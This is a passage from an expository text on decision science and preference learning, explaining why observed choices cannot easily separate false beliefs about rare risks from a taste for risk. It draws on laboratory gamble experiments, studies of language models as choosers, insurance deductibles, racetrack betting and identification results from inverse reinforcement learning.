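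Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, compared the two models on data from 246 online workers. Each worker made 100 choices among three buttons in each of two or three conditions, with feedback on every button. Spektor and Wulff had already fitted a running-average model to each worker and concluded that about a third attended to almost nothing but the latest outcome, with learning rates of 0.85 or more. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi replaced the running average with a small random sample of past outcomes and kept the rest of the model unchanged. They predicted each worker's choices in one condition using parameters fitted to the same worker's other conditions.

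The small-sample model predicted better than the running-average model for 64 percent of the workers. In the two groups that Erev and colleagues examined more closely, people were typically about 16 percentage points more likely to choose an option if it had paid best on the previous trial. The small-sample model predicted about the same difference, while the running-average model predicted 41 points.

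Neither model allows for habit, although the workers in those groups repeated their previous choice about 80 percent of the time. Ignoring habit may account for part of the running average's poor performance. Erev and colleagues simulated people who used the running-average rule but repeated their last choice nine times out of ten. Fitting the rule to their choices without allowing for the repeats raised the estimated rate of random choices from 1 percent to 70 percent.

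In the same data, raising a tax on a risky option led to more accidents. In one group, a safe button paid 0.6. A moderately risky one paid 2 minus the tax, with a 3 percent chance of losing 20 instead, and a reckless one paid 1.5, with a 6 percent chance of losing 20. Raising the tax from 0.4 to 0.8 made the safe button the best on average, but the accident rate rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent. With the higher tax, the reckless button paid the most on ordinary trials, and most choices rest on only a handful of ordinary trials. A learner that assumed the workers knew the odds would have to infer that the tax had increased their taste for risk.

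### The same gambles in three regimes

Barron and Erev picked their gambles to test particular ideas. *A Choice Prediction Competition* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2010) describes a 2008 prediction tournament that used problems a computer generated at random, 60 to build models and another 60 to test them. Each problem offered a sure amount or a gamble with two outcomes, and the sure amount was usually close to the gamble's average. The better outcome was rare in about a third of the problems, and the worse one was rare in another third.

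Each set of problems went to 160 Technion students in three groups. Twenty read the odds and chose once in each of the 60 problems. Forty sampled the options freely in 30 problems each. The other hundred played 12 problems each, every one 100 times in a row, and saw only what their chosen button paid. At the end the computer picked one choice at random and paid its outcome, so even the students who played a gamble 100 times couldn't rely on good and bad luck evening out.

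The table shows how often students took the gamble when one of its outcomes had a chance of 9 percent or less. It averages over both sets and leaves out problems in which one option was at least as good as the other whatever happened.

| Rare outcome of the gamble | Problems | Told the odds | Free sampling | Feedback on the chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The better one | 32 | 67% | 27% | 25% |
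| The worse one | 37 | 22% | 65% | 54% |

In one problem, students chose between a sure 7.0 and a gamble with a 1 percent chance of 16.5 and otherwise 6.9. Of those who read the problem, 85 percent gambled, compared with only 25 percent after sampling and 18 percent with feedback. In another, the choice was between a sure 18.1 and a gamble with a 98 percent chance of 18.2 and otherwise 6.9. There, 10 percent gambled after reading the problem, 75 percent after sampling and 59 percent with feedback.

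Across all problems with an outcome less likely than 0.2, the told group's choices correlated negatively with those of the sampling and feedback groups (between −0.33 and −0.74), so gambles popular with the told group tended to be unpopular with the other two. The sampling and feedback groups largely agreed with each other, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.84. When neither outcome was rare, all three groups tended to make the same choices.

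Erev and colleagues published the first 60 results and invited other researchers to predict the next 60. They scored each model by how many people an experimenter would have to test to get an equally accurate forecast. For the told group, the organizers' own version of prospect theory with noisy choices scored highest, at 81. The best outside entry, a logistic regression, scored 56. For the sampling group, the winner scored 26. It averaged the predictions of four rules, two of them small-sample rules.

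For the feedback group, the best model was again one of the organizers' own, which scored 47. In this model, people recall between one and eight past outcomes of each option, always including the latest, and sometimes press a button at random. The winning entry scored 32.5 and used ACT-R, a general theory of memory in which people recall recent and frequent experiences more easily. None of the leading models for this group needed to represent probabilities.

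Models that predicted one group well failed badly with another. The prospect theory model that scored 81 for readers of the odds scored about 2 in each of the other groups, where predicting an even split on every problem scored between 5 and 7. The winning model for the sampling group also did worse than an even split when it predicted the readers. A learner trained on people who read the odds would expect most people to gamble on a rare prize, but only a quarter do once they have learned from feedback. A learner trained on people with feedback would underestimate how many people gamble after reading the odds in a leaflet.

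The inferred values change as well. The version of prospect theory that best fitted the readers had an exponent of 0.89 for gains and gave a 5 percent chance a weight of about 11 percent. One of the four rules in the sampling group's winning model was also a form of prospect theory. It was fitted to students from the same university choosing among the same gambles, but it had an exponent of 1.19 and gave a 5 percent chance of a gain a weight of about 1.5 percent. The difference in what the two groups knew affected both the fitted weights and the fitted exponent. An analyst who took the exponents as tastes would conclude that readers dislike risk in gains and samplers enjoy it.

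### Asking people for the odds

People's estimates of the odds may not match their choices, so using those estimates in place of the true odds may not fix the error. Barron and Yechiam (2009) found evidence of this mismatch in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*. They had 24 Technion students choose 100 times between losing 3 points for sure and a 15 percent chance of losing 20. The students saw the outcomes of both buttons on every trial, and all got the same sequence, in which the 20-point loss came up exactly 15 times. Nobody could have an unlucky sample or lose track of the gamble by avoiding it. From trial 51 on, the students also estimated the chance of a 20-point loss on the next trial.

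The students estimated the chance of the loss at 27 percent on average, although it had occurred on only about 16 percent of trials so far. At 27 percent, the gamble would lose an average of 5.4 points, nearly twice the sure loss, but the students still gambled on 80 percent of those trials.

Using the students' own estimates makes the learner's problem worse. With σ at 1, a risk-neutral person who knows the true odds would gamble half the time. If we replace the true odds with the stated 27 percent, the predicted gambling rate falls to 8 percent, even further from the students' 80 percent. To get as close as it can, the learner must lower the exponent to about 0.16, compared with 0.47 when it uses the true odds, and its prediction still falls short. The students saw the rare event 16 percent of the time and estimated its chance at 27 percent, but they chose like risk-neutral people who believed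 it was 8 percent.

Barron and Ursino's 2013 paper reports an experiment with the same design and identical figures, so it doesn't count as a replication. Barron and Yechiam repeated the result with other gambles. Over 400 choices each, 40 students estimated the chance of a rare bad outcome at 22 percent on average, when it was actually 15 percent, but still took the option that carried it 81 percent of the time. When the rare event was a prize, 20 students put its chance at 21 percent on average but took the gamble on only 23 percent of trials. All 20 overestimated the prize's chance but chose as if they underweighted it. Barron and Yechiam also cite earlier work with free sampling in which people's estimates were roughly right but their choices still underweighted the rare event.

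Right after a loss, estimates and choices moved in opposite directions. In the first experiment, students judged another loss less likely (18 percent, compared with 28 percent after a blank), yet they gambled less often. Barron and Yechiam found the same split outside the laboratory in a 2002 survey of 85 Israeli students, after two years of frequent suicide bombings. Students asked about their behavior said they were more cautious the day after a fatal attack, while students asked about the risk said another attack was less likely on such days. In fact, attacks were almost twice as likely the day after an attack, though the evidence for that difference was weak.

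One explanation is that the two tasks draw on memory differently. A question about the odds calls up the rare events, which are memorable, and a person unsure of a small probability has more room to overestimate it than to underestimate it. People can choose a button without estimating anything, by recalling a few outcomes. Still, among the 40 students with 400 trials, those who gave higher estimates gambled less (a correlation of −0.48). A learner may therefore be able to use stated odds to rank people by how worried they are, but not to infer how much weight the rare event carried in anyone's choices.

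Counting the outcomes doesn't fully close the gap between reading the odds and experiencing them. Barron and Ursino had 121 students in the Boston area choose between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one, such as a 90 percent chance of a modest sum and a 10 percent chance of $40. They first adjusted the smaller prize until each student, reading the odds, found the two about equally good. Some students then read the odds again, while others drew every ball from two boxes of 100, with pencil and paper to keep count. The readers chose the long shot 56 percent of the time, and the students who drew the balls chose it 38 percent of the time. A counted 10 percent therefore got less weight than a printed one, but not necessarily less than 10 percent, because the smaller prize was set by choices on paper, where people tend to overweight long shots. The result is compatible with Aydogan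 and Gao's urn experiment, in which full counts made the reversed weighting curve disappear.

A learner also cannot assume that people who once read the odds still act on them. Erev writes in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* that feedback reverses people's first reaction to a description and leads most of them to behave as if they believe "it won't happen to me". Barron and Ursino cite several experiments in which people could see the full probabilities and still underweighted rare events once they chose repeatedly.

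### A risk attitude inside the learning rule

The models so far treat learning as a flawed way of finding out the odds, but the learning rule itself can also be read as containing an attitude to risk. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) developed algorithms that take risk into account while learning by trial and error. The usual approach transforms the total reward, much as a utility function does. Mihatsch and Neuneier instead transformed the prediction errors, which are the gaps between expected and actual results, and showed that the resulting algorithms still converge.

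The simplest transformation uses one learning rate for good surprises and another for bad ones. Let r be the rate for bad surprises divided by the rate for good ones. For a chance p of losing X, with nothing lost otherwise, the remembered value settles around the point where the upward and downward moves cancel. If both rates are small, this happens at a loss of

r · p · X / (1 − p + r · p)

With r = 1, this is the true average, pX. Suppose a person with r = 0.5, who reacts half as strongly to bad surprises as to good ones, faces our 5 percent chance of losing 20. Their value for the gamble settles at a loss of 0.51 instead of the true 1, so they prefer it to the sure loss. With r = 2, it settles at a loss of 1.90, and they avoid the gamble.

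As with the backup gamble, an observer can describe the person with r = 0.5 in two ways. The person may know the odds and have an exponent of 0.82, which makes the gamble exactly as bad as a sure loss of 0.51, or may be risk-neutral and believe that the chance of losing is 2.6 percent. Both descriptions fit every choice between this gamble and a sure loss, but neither describes what the person stores, which is a single number containing no probability or utility. *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning*, a later paper with almost the same title, shows more generally that applying a utility function to the surprises changes the effective rewards and probabilities together. With a suitable function, the program reproduces prospect theory's attitudes to gains and losses and its probability curve.

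Whether r counts as a taste depends on where it came from. An engineer who sets r at 2 because a crash would be bad has put a value into the program. A driver who gives little weight to near misses and remembers the smooth trips may have the same kind of asymmetry in reverse. It seems wrong to say that this driver values danger, even though the choices alone would look the same if the driver did.

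Asymmetric learning can't explain the underweighting of rare events on its own, however. A person with r below 1 looks risk-seeking for both gains and losses, whether the rare outcome is good or bad, and a person with r above 1 looks risk-averse throughout. Barron and Erev's data fit neither pattern. Among the gains, the low share for the 10 percent chance of 32 requires bad surprises to count for more than good ones, while the majority for the 90 percent chance of 10 requires them to count for less. The losses contain the same contradiction, so separate rates for gains and losses wouldn't help. The asymmetry may still act alongside small samples and could pull an estimated exponent in either direction.

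People's attitude to risk may also change from one trial to the next. A theory of how the brain's basal ganglia learn predicts that a good surprise makes people more willing to take a risk and a bad surprise makes them less willing. Moeller, Grohn and colleagues (2021) report behavioral evidence for this link in *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking*. If they are right, a learner that fits one stable risk preference will average over a changing one.

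### Language models as choosers

Some language models, when they learn from feedback, underweight rare events more than people do. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, tested 110 people and two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each made 100 choices between two options and saw both payoffs after each choice.

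In one task, people and models chose between 0 for sure and a gamble that paid 1 with a 90 percent chance and otherwise lost 10. The gamble loses slightly on average, but people took it 71 percent of the time, and the models took it 74 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the model and how it received its history. Another task reversed the signs, so the gamble had a 10 percent chance of paying 10 and otherwise lost 1. People took this favorable gamble 28 percent of the time, Gemini about 15 percent, and GPT-4o mini 33 or 49 percent.

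The models seem to have reached these shares in a different way from the people. Someone who always picks whatever paid more on the previous trial would take the first gamble 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent. Averaged over four tasks, the models' choices matched this rule in 78 to 91 percent of cases, and people's in 67 percent. After a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided the gamble for one trial and then went back to it. People were least sensitive to the rare event three trials after it happened, then became more sensitive again, as if they thought it was due. Some models received every past outcome in each prompt and could have computed the averages, but they still relied mainly on the latest result.

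A larger study suggests that newer reasoning models do better when they are given a record of past outcomes. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models and 360 people a small set of gambles, each presented either with its odds or as a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. The models didn't learn from their own choices, so the study tests only how they read a record. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose much like someone who maximizes the average payoff, and their choices shifted only moderately when a list replaced the odds. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 shifted a lot. Neither study had a reasoning model learn from feedback on its own choices.

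Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices, as a preference learner would. Its risk parameter is 1 for a risk-neutral chooser and higher for a risk-seeking one. The estimate for GPT-4.1 was 0.79 with stated odds and 1.53 with lists of outcomes, so the same model looks risk-averse or risk-seeking depending on how it got its information. The exact figures mean little, because the fit was poor and GPT-4.1's choices between gains looked close to random when it had only the lists. The estimates were 0.87 and 1.01 for GPT-5.1, and 0.87 and 0.98 for people.

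Even the estimates for people depend on the form of the model. Ge and colleagues fitted a second version of prospect theory, which used a single noise setting instead of separate ones for gains and losses, and added a parameter for loss aversion. It fitted the choices about as well as the first, but with stated odds its estimate of people's risk parameter was 0.04, which would make them extremely risk-averse.

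## Why choices alone do not tell a false belief from a taste

The 72 percent of samplers who took the backup gamble could have an exponent of 0.75 and know that the chance of the loss is 10 percent, or they could have an exponent of 1 and believe the chance is 6.4 percent. Many other pairs of exponent and belief fit just as well. People with an exponent of 0.6, who like risk much more, would choose the same way if they believed the chance was 12.4 percent, and so would people with an exponent of 1.2, who dislike risk, if they believed it was 4.4 percent.

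Econometricians call this a failure of identification. Solving it requires a different kind of data or an assumption that rules out some of the pairs.

### Counting the unknowns

Rawat and Rust set out the problem for decisions that unfold over many steps. An observer sees someone in one of |S| situations, each offering |A| actions, and records how often they take each action. The shares in any situation add up to one, so the last follows from the others, and complete knowledge of the person's behavior comes to |S|(|A| − 1) numbers. The observer wants to learn the rewards, the person's beliefs about which situation follows each action, and the discount factor, which measures how much less a later payoff counts than an earlier one. Rawat and Rust count 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| of these unknowns. With ten situations and three actions, the behavior supplies 20 numbers and there are 321 unknowns,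 300 of them beliefs. (Thirty of the beliefs are redundant, because each set of probabilities also adds up to one.)

Under the logit rule, the shares reveal only how much better one action is than another:

ln(P(a) / P(a′)) = [Q(a) − Q(a′)] / σ

Q(a) is the total value of action a, including whatever it leads to later. For the students who sampled the backup gamble, the log odds of choosing it were ln(0.72/0.28), or 0.94, so its Q was 0.94 units of utility higher than that of the sure loss. We can infer only this difference from their choices. Q multiplies beliefs by values before adding them up, so different combinations of beliefs and values could produce the same difference.

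A learner that allows any reward can fit the behavior perfectly by copying it. Rawat and Rust's example sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. In the backup gamble, this gives −0.33 for taking the chance and −1.27 for taking the sure loss. The logit rule turns these rewards back into 72 and 28 percent, although they were calculated without using the losses or the odds.

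More sensible-looking rewards can be wrong in the same way. Suppose we attach an arbitrary bonus h to every situation, pay it on arrival and take it back on departure:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · Σ p(s′|s, a) · h(s′) − h(s)

Here β is the discount factor and p(s′|s, a) is the chance that action a leads from situation s to situation s′. The bonuses cancel out over time, so r and r′ produce the same behavior as long as p stays the same, but they predict different behavior when p changes. A learner could therefore predict a person's past choices very accurately and still be wrong about what they would do if the risk went up.

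### Assuming the beliefs, or assuming the rewards

Rational expectations assumes that people's beliefs match the true frequencies in the world. This removes most of the unknowns, because the observer can measure those frequencies instead of asking people what they believe. In the example with ten situations, it removes the 300 beliefs. If the observer also fixes the discount factor, only the 20 rewards remain unknown, and the observer can solve for them exactly from the 20 observed numbers.

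The count of 20 already depends on the observer knowing the reward of one action in every situation, which Rawat and Rust call the anchor action. For readers of serialized fiction, who can stop at any episode, analysts have set the reward for stopping at zero. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor produces wrong rewards even though the model fits the behavior perfectly. A wrong assumption about beliefs has the same effect, as in the nine-draw example.

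Researchers have practical reasons for making the assumption anyway. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, point out that objective probabilities are clear for lotteries and roulette, but in most other settings they don't exist or are very hard to assess. Analysts usually estimate the probabilities from records of what happened and then treat the estimates as people's beliefs. Some let beliefs vary from person to person, but typically center them on the objective figure. Allowing this variation helps less with rare events than it might seem to, because the beliefs in the nine-draw example were also right on average.

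An observer who already knows the rewards can instead infer the beliefs from the choices. Rawat and Rust give the example of serving in tennis. It seems safe to assume that servers want to win the game, so the reward is 1 for winning it and 0 for losing it. The situations are the possible scores, and the actions are the directions of the serve. The observer doesn't know how likely the server thinks each direction is to lead to a better score, but can infer this from the serves, given some restrictions on the form of the beliefs.

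Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied the serves of top professionals. If the players were mixing their serves as game theory recommends, every serving strategy would give the same chance of winning the game. The researchers rejected this prediction. For most elite servers, the best strategy the researchers could compute would have won significantly more games than the mixture the player used.

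An analyst who fixes the reward can attribute the shortfall to mistaken beliefs about which serves work, but a server may also choose easier serves to spare a sore shoulder. If the reward leaves out the soreness, that choice will look like a misjudgment of the odds. This error is the reverse of mistaking ignorance for a taste. It can also occur in the laboratory, where the experimenter knows the payoffs in points but not how much the student values the points. Fixing α at 1 turns the 72 percent into a believed chance of 6.4 percent, but that estimate is right only if the group is risk-neutral.

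### Simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits a person's behavior does not reveal the person's real values. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into behavior, with all its biases and false beliefs. They assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation could not help.

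Their first theorem is that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the observed behavior. An assistant that makes no further assumptions therefore can't rule out any reward. Whatever policy it follows on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the behavior makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

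To see whether simplicity helps, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Applied to the person who never backs up the hard drive, their three simplest explanations are absurd:

- The person wants nothing, and skips backups by reflex.
- The person wants to skip backups for its own sake, and does so with perfect rationality.
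- The person hates skipping backups, and always picks the worst option.

An explanation that reproduces the behavior has to contain it, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behavior alone. Each of these three adds only a line or two to that program. A realistic account must also specify the person's biases and how strong they are, which should make it longer. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last claim by arguing that human judgment is intricate, but they leave it as a conjecture.

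Another of their results doesn't need the conjecture. If a reward and a planner fit the behavior, then so do the opposite reward and a planner that gets everything backwards, and reversing both adds almost nothing to the program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person who wants to keep their files from one who wants to lose them and is hopeless at it. (Both results assume a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one any explanation can be short.)

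People dismiss the idea that the person wants to lose the files because they already assume a good deal about what others want and how badly they are likely to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that a learner needs some of them because observation alone can't supply them. Later identification results have tended to add such assumptions. Rawat and Rust describe a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that watching someone in two environments with sufficiently different odds determines the rewards up to a constant. The proof relies on the person planning well and knowing the odds in both environments, so it does not cover someone who doesn't know them in either.

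Preferring the simpler explanation does not help choose between the sensible ones either, because for the backup gamble, a lower exponent and a lower believed chance each need one adjustable number. A record of what the person has seen could favor one over the other. Estimators that model beliefs explicitly rely on such records, but they have to assume how people form beliefs from what they saw.

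### Different payoffs, same chance

Economists have had more success with choices that differ in carefully chosen ways. The simplest variation keeps the chance fixed and changes the payoffs, though not every change of payoffs works. Let w be the weight a person puts on a possible loss of X, whether it comes from a belief or from something else. The sure loss that seems equally bad is w^(1/α) · X, which is the formula behind the assistant's price for protection. Doubling X therefore doubles the sure loss, whatever α is. Someone who would pay 2 points to escape a chance of losing 32 would pay 1 to escape the same chance of losing 16, so the second price adds no information.

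The price a person would pay for partial protection can show whether they have a false belief or a taste for risk. Suppose that a service can recover half the lost files, so that a drive failure loses the customer 16 points instead of 32. Again let the true chance of failure be 10 percent, and take a person who would pay 2 points for full protection. This person may be risk-neutral and put the chance at 6.25 percent, in which case half the protection is worth half as much, or 1 point. Or the person may know the odds and have an exponent of about 0.83. Each further point lost then hurts less, so halving the loss removes less than half of the hurt, and half the protection is worth only about 0.79 points.

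Barseghyan and colleagues prove a general version of this in their 2018 survey. If a single number ranks people by risk aversion, the prices someone would pay for two levels of cover fit exactly one combination of that number and the weight w.

The same four economists had already applied the idea to real insurance policies. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) studied 4,170 American households that bought car and home insurance from one company. Each household had chosen its deductibles, the part of any claim the customer pays, from menus with more than two options. The researchers estimated each household's chance of a claim from more than a million yearly records for each type of policy, then fitted the curvature of utility together with a curve from probabilities to weights that could take almost any shape. Households behaved as if a 2 percent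 risk were 8 percent, a 5 percent risk 11 percent, and a 10 percent risk 16 percent. These distortions generally affected their choices more than curvature did.

The households gave rare losses too much weight, whereas people who sample gambles in the laboratory give them too little. Insurance customers are told their premiums and deductibles but not their chance of a claim, so they match neither the people who are told the odds nor those who learn them by sampling. Barseghyan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether the households overestimated their risks or knew them and gave them too much weight.

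This way of separating curvature from weight also assumes that w stays the same when the payoffs change, which can fail for people who rely on small samples. In the nine-draw example, 63 percent would gamble whether the possible loss was 20 points or 200.

With σ still at 1, a learner that can adjust both the exponent and the weight fits these two shares exactly at an exponent of 0 and a weight of 0.47. These values imply that the group doesn't care how much it loses and treats a 5 percent risk almost like a coin flip. Both implications are false, but because the fit is perfect, the analyst has no reason to doubt them.

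### Two losses that change places

Even a correct estimate of the weight may reflect either a false belief or a decision weight, and only a household with a false belief has anything to learn from the insurer's records. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*, show that with a single uncertain event, both readings lead to the same formula:

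U = ω · u(outcome if the event happens) + (1 − ω) · u(outcome if it doesn't)

The weight ω is the person's mistaken belief ψ(p) under misperception, and the decision weight π(p) under probability weighting. No set of choices about the single event can separate the two, because both readings allow the same weights.

With two possible losses, choices can distinguish a false belief from a taste, because in modern versions of prospect theory the weight on an outcome depends on how it ranks against the others. The worse loss, with probability p₁, gets the weight π(p₁). The milder one, with probability p₂, gets π(p₁ + p₂) − π(p₁), the weight added by including its probability. Beliefs don't depend on rank in this way. Someone who overestimates the chance of a car accident will do so whether the accident would cost them more or less than a burst pipe.

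The difference can be large. In their simulations, Barseghyan and colleagues use the curve π(p) = 0.061 + 1.186p − 2.634p², which is based on their insurance estimates. If two losses each have a 9.1 percent chance, the worse one gets a weight of 0.147 and the milder one 0.042. A person who misperceives the odds according to the same curve would instead give both a weight of 0.147.

An insurance customer's deductibles determine which loss is worse. Suppose someone who weights probabilities has a higher deductible on their car than on their house. Ignoring the curvature of utility, cutting the car deductible by $100 is worth $14.70 to them. Once the car deductible is the lower one, another $100 cut is worth only about $4.20. They therefore have a strong reason to stop cutting when the two deductibles are equal, a reason that a customer who merely misjudges the odds doesn't have.

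Barseghyan and colleagues simulated 5,000 customers who each chose two deductibles from $100, $250, $500 and $1,000. All the customers in a simulation had the same preferences, but their chances of a loss and their premiums differed, and random noise altered about a fifth of the choices. In some simulations the customers misperceived the odds, and in others they weighted probabilities. The researchers set the curvature of utility so that the average customer was about equally cautious in both cases. The correlation between the two deductibles was 0.05 when customers misperceived the odds and 0.70 when they weighted probabilities. In the second case, most customers chose the same deductible twice.

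A different kind of misperception might have produced the clustering, so the researchers also fitted the misperception model to the choices of the customers who weighted probabilities. They let the beliefs, curvature and noise vary. The best fit produced a correlation of 0.03, far below 0.70.

These are invented customers, and real ones may choose matching deductibles because that is easier or an agent suggests it. The prediction also depends on the shape of the weighting curve. If weights were proportional to probabilities, rank would make no difference. A curve that underweights rare events would push customers away from equal deductibles. With π(p) = p^1.5, for example, the milder of two 9.1 percent risks gets a weight of 0.050 and the worse one only 0.027. An analyst who expected matching deductibles would miss this kind of weighting.

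The survey notes that people may also misperceive the odds and then weight the misperceived odds, so an estimated curve combines both effects. Rank cannot show whether people act on their beliefs either. The Technion students estimated the chance of a loss at 27 percent but gambled as if it were 8 percent, and neither figure need depend on which loss is worse.

### Bets on more than one horse

Racetrack betting provides data on real choices about several events at once. Bettors overvalue horses that are unlikely to win, which is called the favorite–longshot bias. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) documented it using all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Betting on the favorite in every race lost 5.5 percent of the money staked, betting at random lost 23 percent, and betting on horses at odds of 100/1 or longer lost about 61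 percent.

Bettors who back long shots may know each horse's true chance of winning and love risk, or they may be risk-neutral and overrate the long shots. Take a horse at exactly 100/1, which returns $101 for a winning $1 bet, and suppose that such bets lose 61 percent on average. The horse must then win about 0.39 percent of the time. A risk-loving bettor who knows this must value $101 about 259 times as much as $1, instead of 101 times as much. A risk-neutral bettor must believe that the horse wins 1 time in 101, about 2.6 times too often. Snowberg and Wolfers show that repeating this calculation at every price gives either a utility function or a set of beliefs that fully explains bets on the winner.

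To separate the two, they turned to bets on more than one horse. An exacta names the first two horses in order, a quinella names the first two in either order, and a trifecta names the first three in order. A risk lover values an exacta by its overall odds and pays extra because those odds are long. A bettor who misjudges the odds horse by horse multiplies two ordinary misjudgments, and the result is usually less extreme.

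Their example has one horse at 4/1 and another at 9/1. A risk-neutral bettor willing to accept these odds must think the horses' chances of winning are 1 in 5 and 1 in 10. By a standard approximation in racing research, if the 4/1 horse wins, the other horse's chance of coming second is its share of the remaining probability, 0.1/0.8, or 1 in 8. Multiplying 1/5 by 1/8 gives 1 in 40, so the exacta should pay 39/1. With the order reversed, the same steps give 1 in 45, or 44/1. The average exacta odds in the data were 39/1 and 44/1.

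The table compares each theory's predictions with the actual prices of winning bets. The errors are average percentages of the actual price.

| Bet | Bets priced | Error if bettors love risk | Error if bettors misperceive odds | Share of bets where misperception came closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

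The misperception model did better on all three, although only slightly on quinellas, and its own errors were large. A stricter test used the prices of both the exacta and the quinella to predict which of the top two horses had won. In 60,288 races, the misperception model's predictions were positively related to the results (coefficient 0.63), while the love-of-risk model's were negatively related (−0.59). The love-of-risk model underestimated how often the winning order would occur because it treated the long odds of an exacta as a sign that bettors were paying extra for the risk.

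These results depend on bettors judging a compound bet one horse at a time. If they judged an exacta as a single long shot and misperceived its overall chance, the prices would be the same as under love of risk. Snowberg and Wolfers cite earlier experiments in which people judged such gambles in stages. They also acknowledge that one can interpret the misperceptions as a preference for certain kinds of gamble. So the racetrack data favor the explanation that bettors distort probabilities over a curved utility for money, but they do not show whether the distortion is a false belief or a decision weight.

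The bettors overrate rare wins, whereas people who sample a gamble with a rare prize underrate them. A learner that assumed everyone knew the odds would wrongly infer a love of risk at the track and a fear of it in the laboratory. An assistant that relied on the inference about the bettors would keep placing long-shot bets for them, losing about 61 cents on the dollar.

### Matching the data to the question

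Experimenters can also test for a false belief by changing how people learn the odds, since hearing the true odds should change the choices only of people who didn't know them. The Technion students who read the odds took the backup gamble half as often as those who sampled, but that gap doesn't measure false belief alone, because people who read the odds tend to overweight rare events. Experimenters can partly solve this problem by using a method that measures utility regardless of how people weight probabilities.

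| What the observer has | What it can separate | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs that vary while the chance stays fixed, including partial protection | Utility curvature from the weight on the event | The weight may be a belief or a decision weight, and it may shift with the payoffs if people rely on small samples |
| Several ranked outcomes whose order differs between options | Misperceived odds from rank-dependent weighting | People may match their choices out of habit, or may both misperceive and weight the odds |
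| Prices of compound bets | A curved utility for money from a distorted treatment of probability | People may judge the compound bet as a whole |
| The same choice under a changed information regime | A false belief from a stable taste for risk | The new regime may change the weighting as well as the belief |
| Known rewards | Different beliefs from one another | Any motive missing from the rewards will look like a false belief |

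## Estimating values with a model of what the person knew

The person with the hard drive has watched one drive run for fifteen years without failing, and a learner can use that record in its model instead of the true failure rate. The learner must still assume how people form beliefs from such a record, but experimenters can test that assumption in the laboratory, where they see every draw.

### A learner that models the sample

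The repair takes four steps.

1. Record how each person came to know the odds: told, free sampling, feedback on the chosen option, or feedback on all options.
2. Work out what each option was worth to the person given the outcomes they saw. If nobody recorded those outcomes, average over all the samples they might have seen.
3. Estimate three things together: the curvature of utility, the number of outcomes behind each choice, and the noise.
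4. Check the fitted model by predicting choices that people made under another information regime.

Suppose the person bases a choice on n outcomes of a gamble, k of them losses. (For someone who recalls only a handful of past outcomes, n is the size of the handful.) If they take the sample at face value, they act as if the chance of a loss were k/n. In the choice between losing 1 for sure and a 5 percent chance of losing 20, the logit rule then gives

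P(gamble | k) = 1 / (1 + exp[((k/n) · 20^α − 1) / σ])

When nobody recorded k, the learner averages over its possible values:

P(gamble) = Σ_k Binomial(k; n, p) · P(gamble | k)

The first factor is the binomial chance of seeing k losses in n draws. The formula still uses the true odds p, but now to describe what the person is likely to have seen, whereas the naive learner treated p as the person's beliefs. As in the economists' models that Rawat and Rust describe, a consistent person looks random because the observer doesn't see something, in this case the sample.

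The binomial formula assumes that n was fixed in advance. Someone who stops sampling right after a loss will have seen losses more often than the formula predicts.

The learner also needs to account for whether a person uses the same sample for several choices. Someone who draws nine times and then chooses twice has the same k for both choices, while someone who recalls a new sample before each choice gets a new k. With n = 9, α = 1 and σ = 1, the first person makes the same choice both times 64 percent of the time, and the second does so 50 percent of the time.

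### What each sample reveals

A large group of people each draw nine times from our gamble, this time with the same noise that the learner assumes, σ = 1. The table shows how often they gamble under two values of α.

| Losses seen in nine draws | Share of people | Gamble if α = 1 | Gamble if α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% | 49% |
| 2 | 6% | 3% | 25% |
| Whole group | 100% | 53% | 62% |

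People who never saw the loss think they are choosing between losing 1 and losing nothing. The exponent α doesn't change the value of either option, so they gamble 73 percent of the time regardless. A naive learner treats their choices as the strongest evidence of risk seeking. If it is fitted to those choices alone, no exponent is low enough to match them, since even an α of zero predicts gambling only 72 percent of the time.

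These people's choices do reveal the noise, σ. The logarithm of their odds of gambling equals 1/σ, so if 73 percent of them gamble, σ is 1. Once the learner knows σ, it can estimate α from the choices of the people who saw the loss. If 23 percent of those who saw it once gamble, α is 1, and if 49 percent do, α is 0.75.

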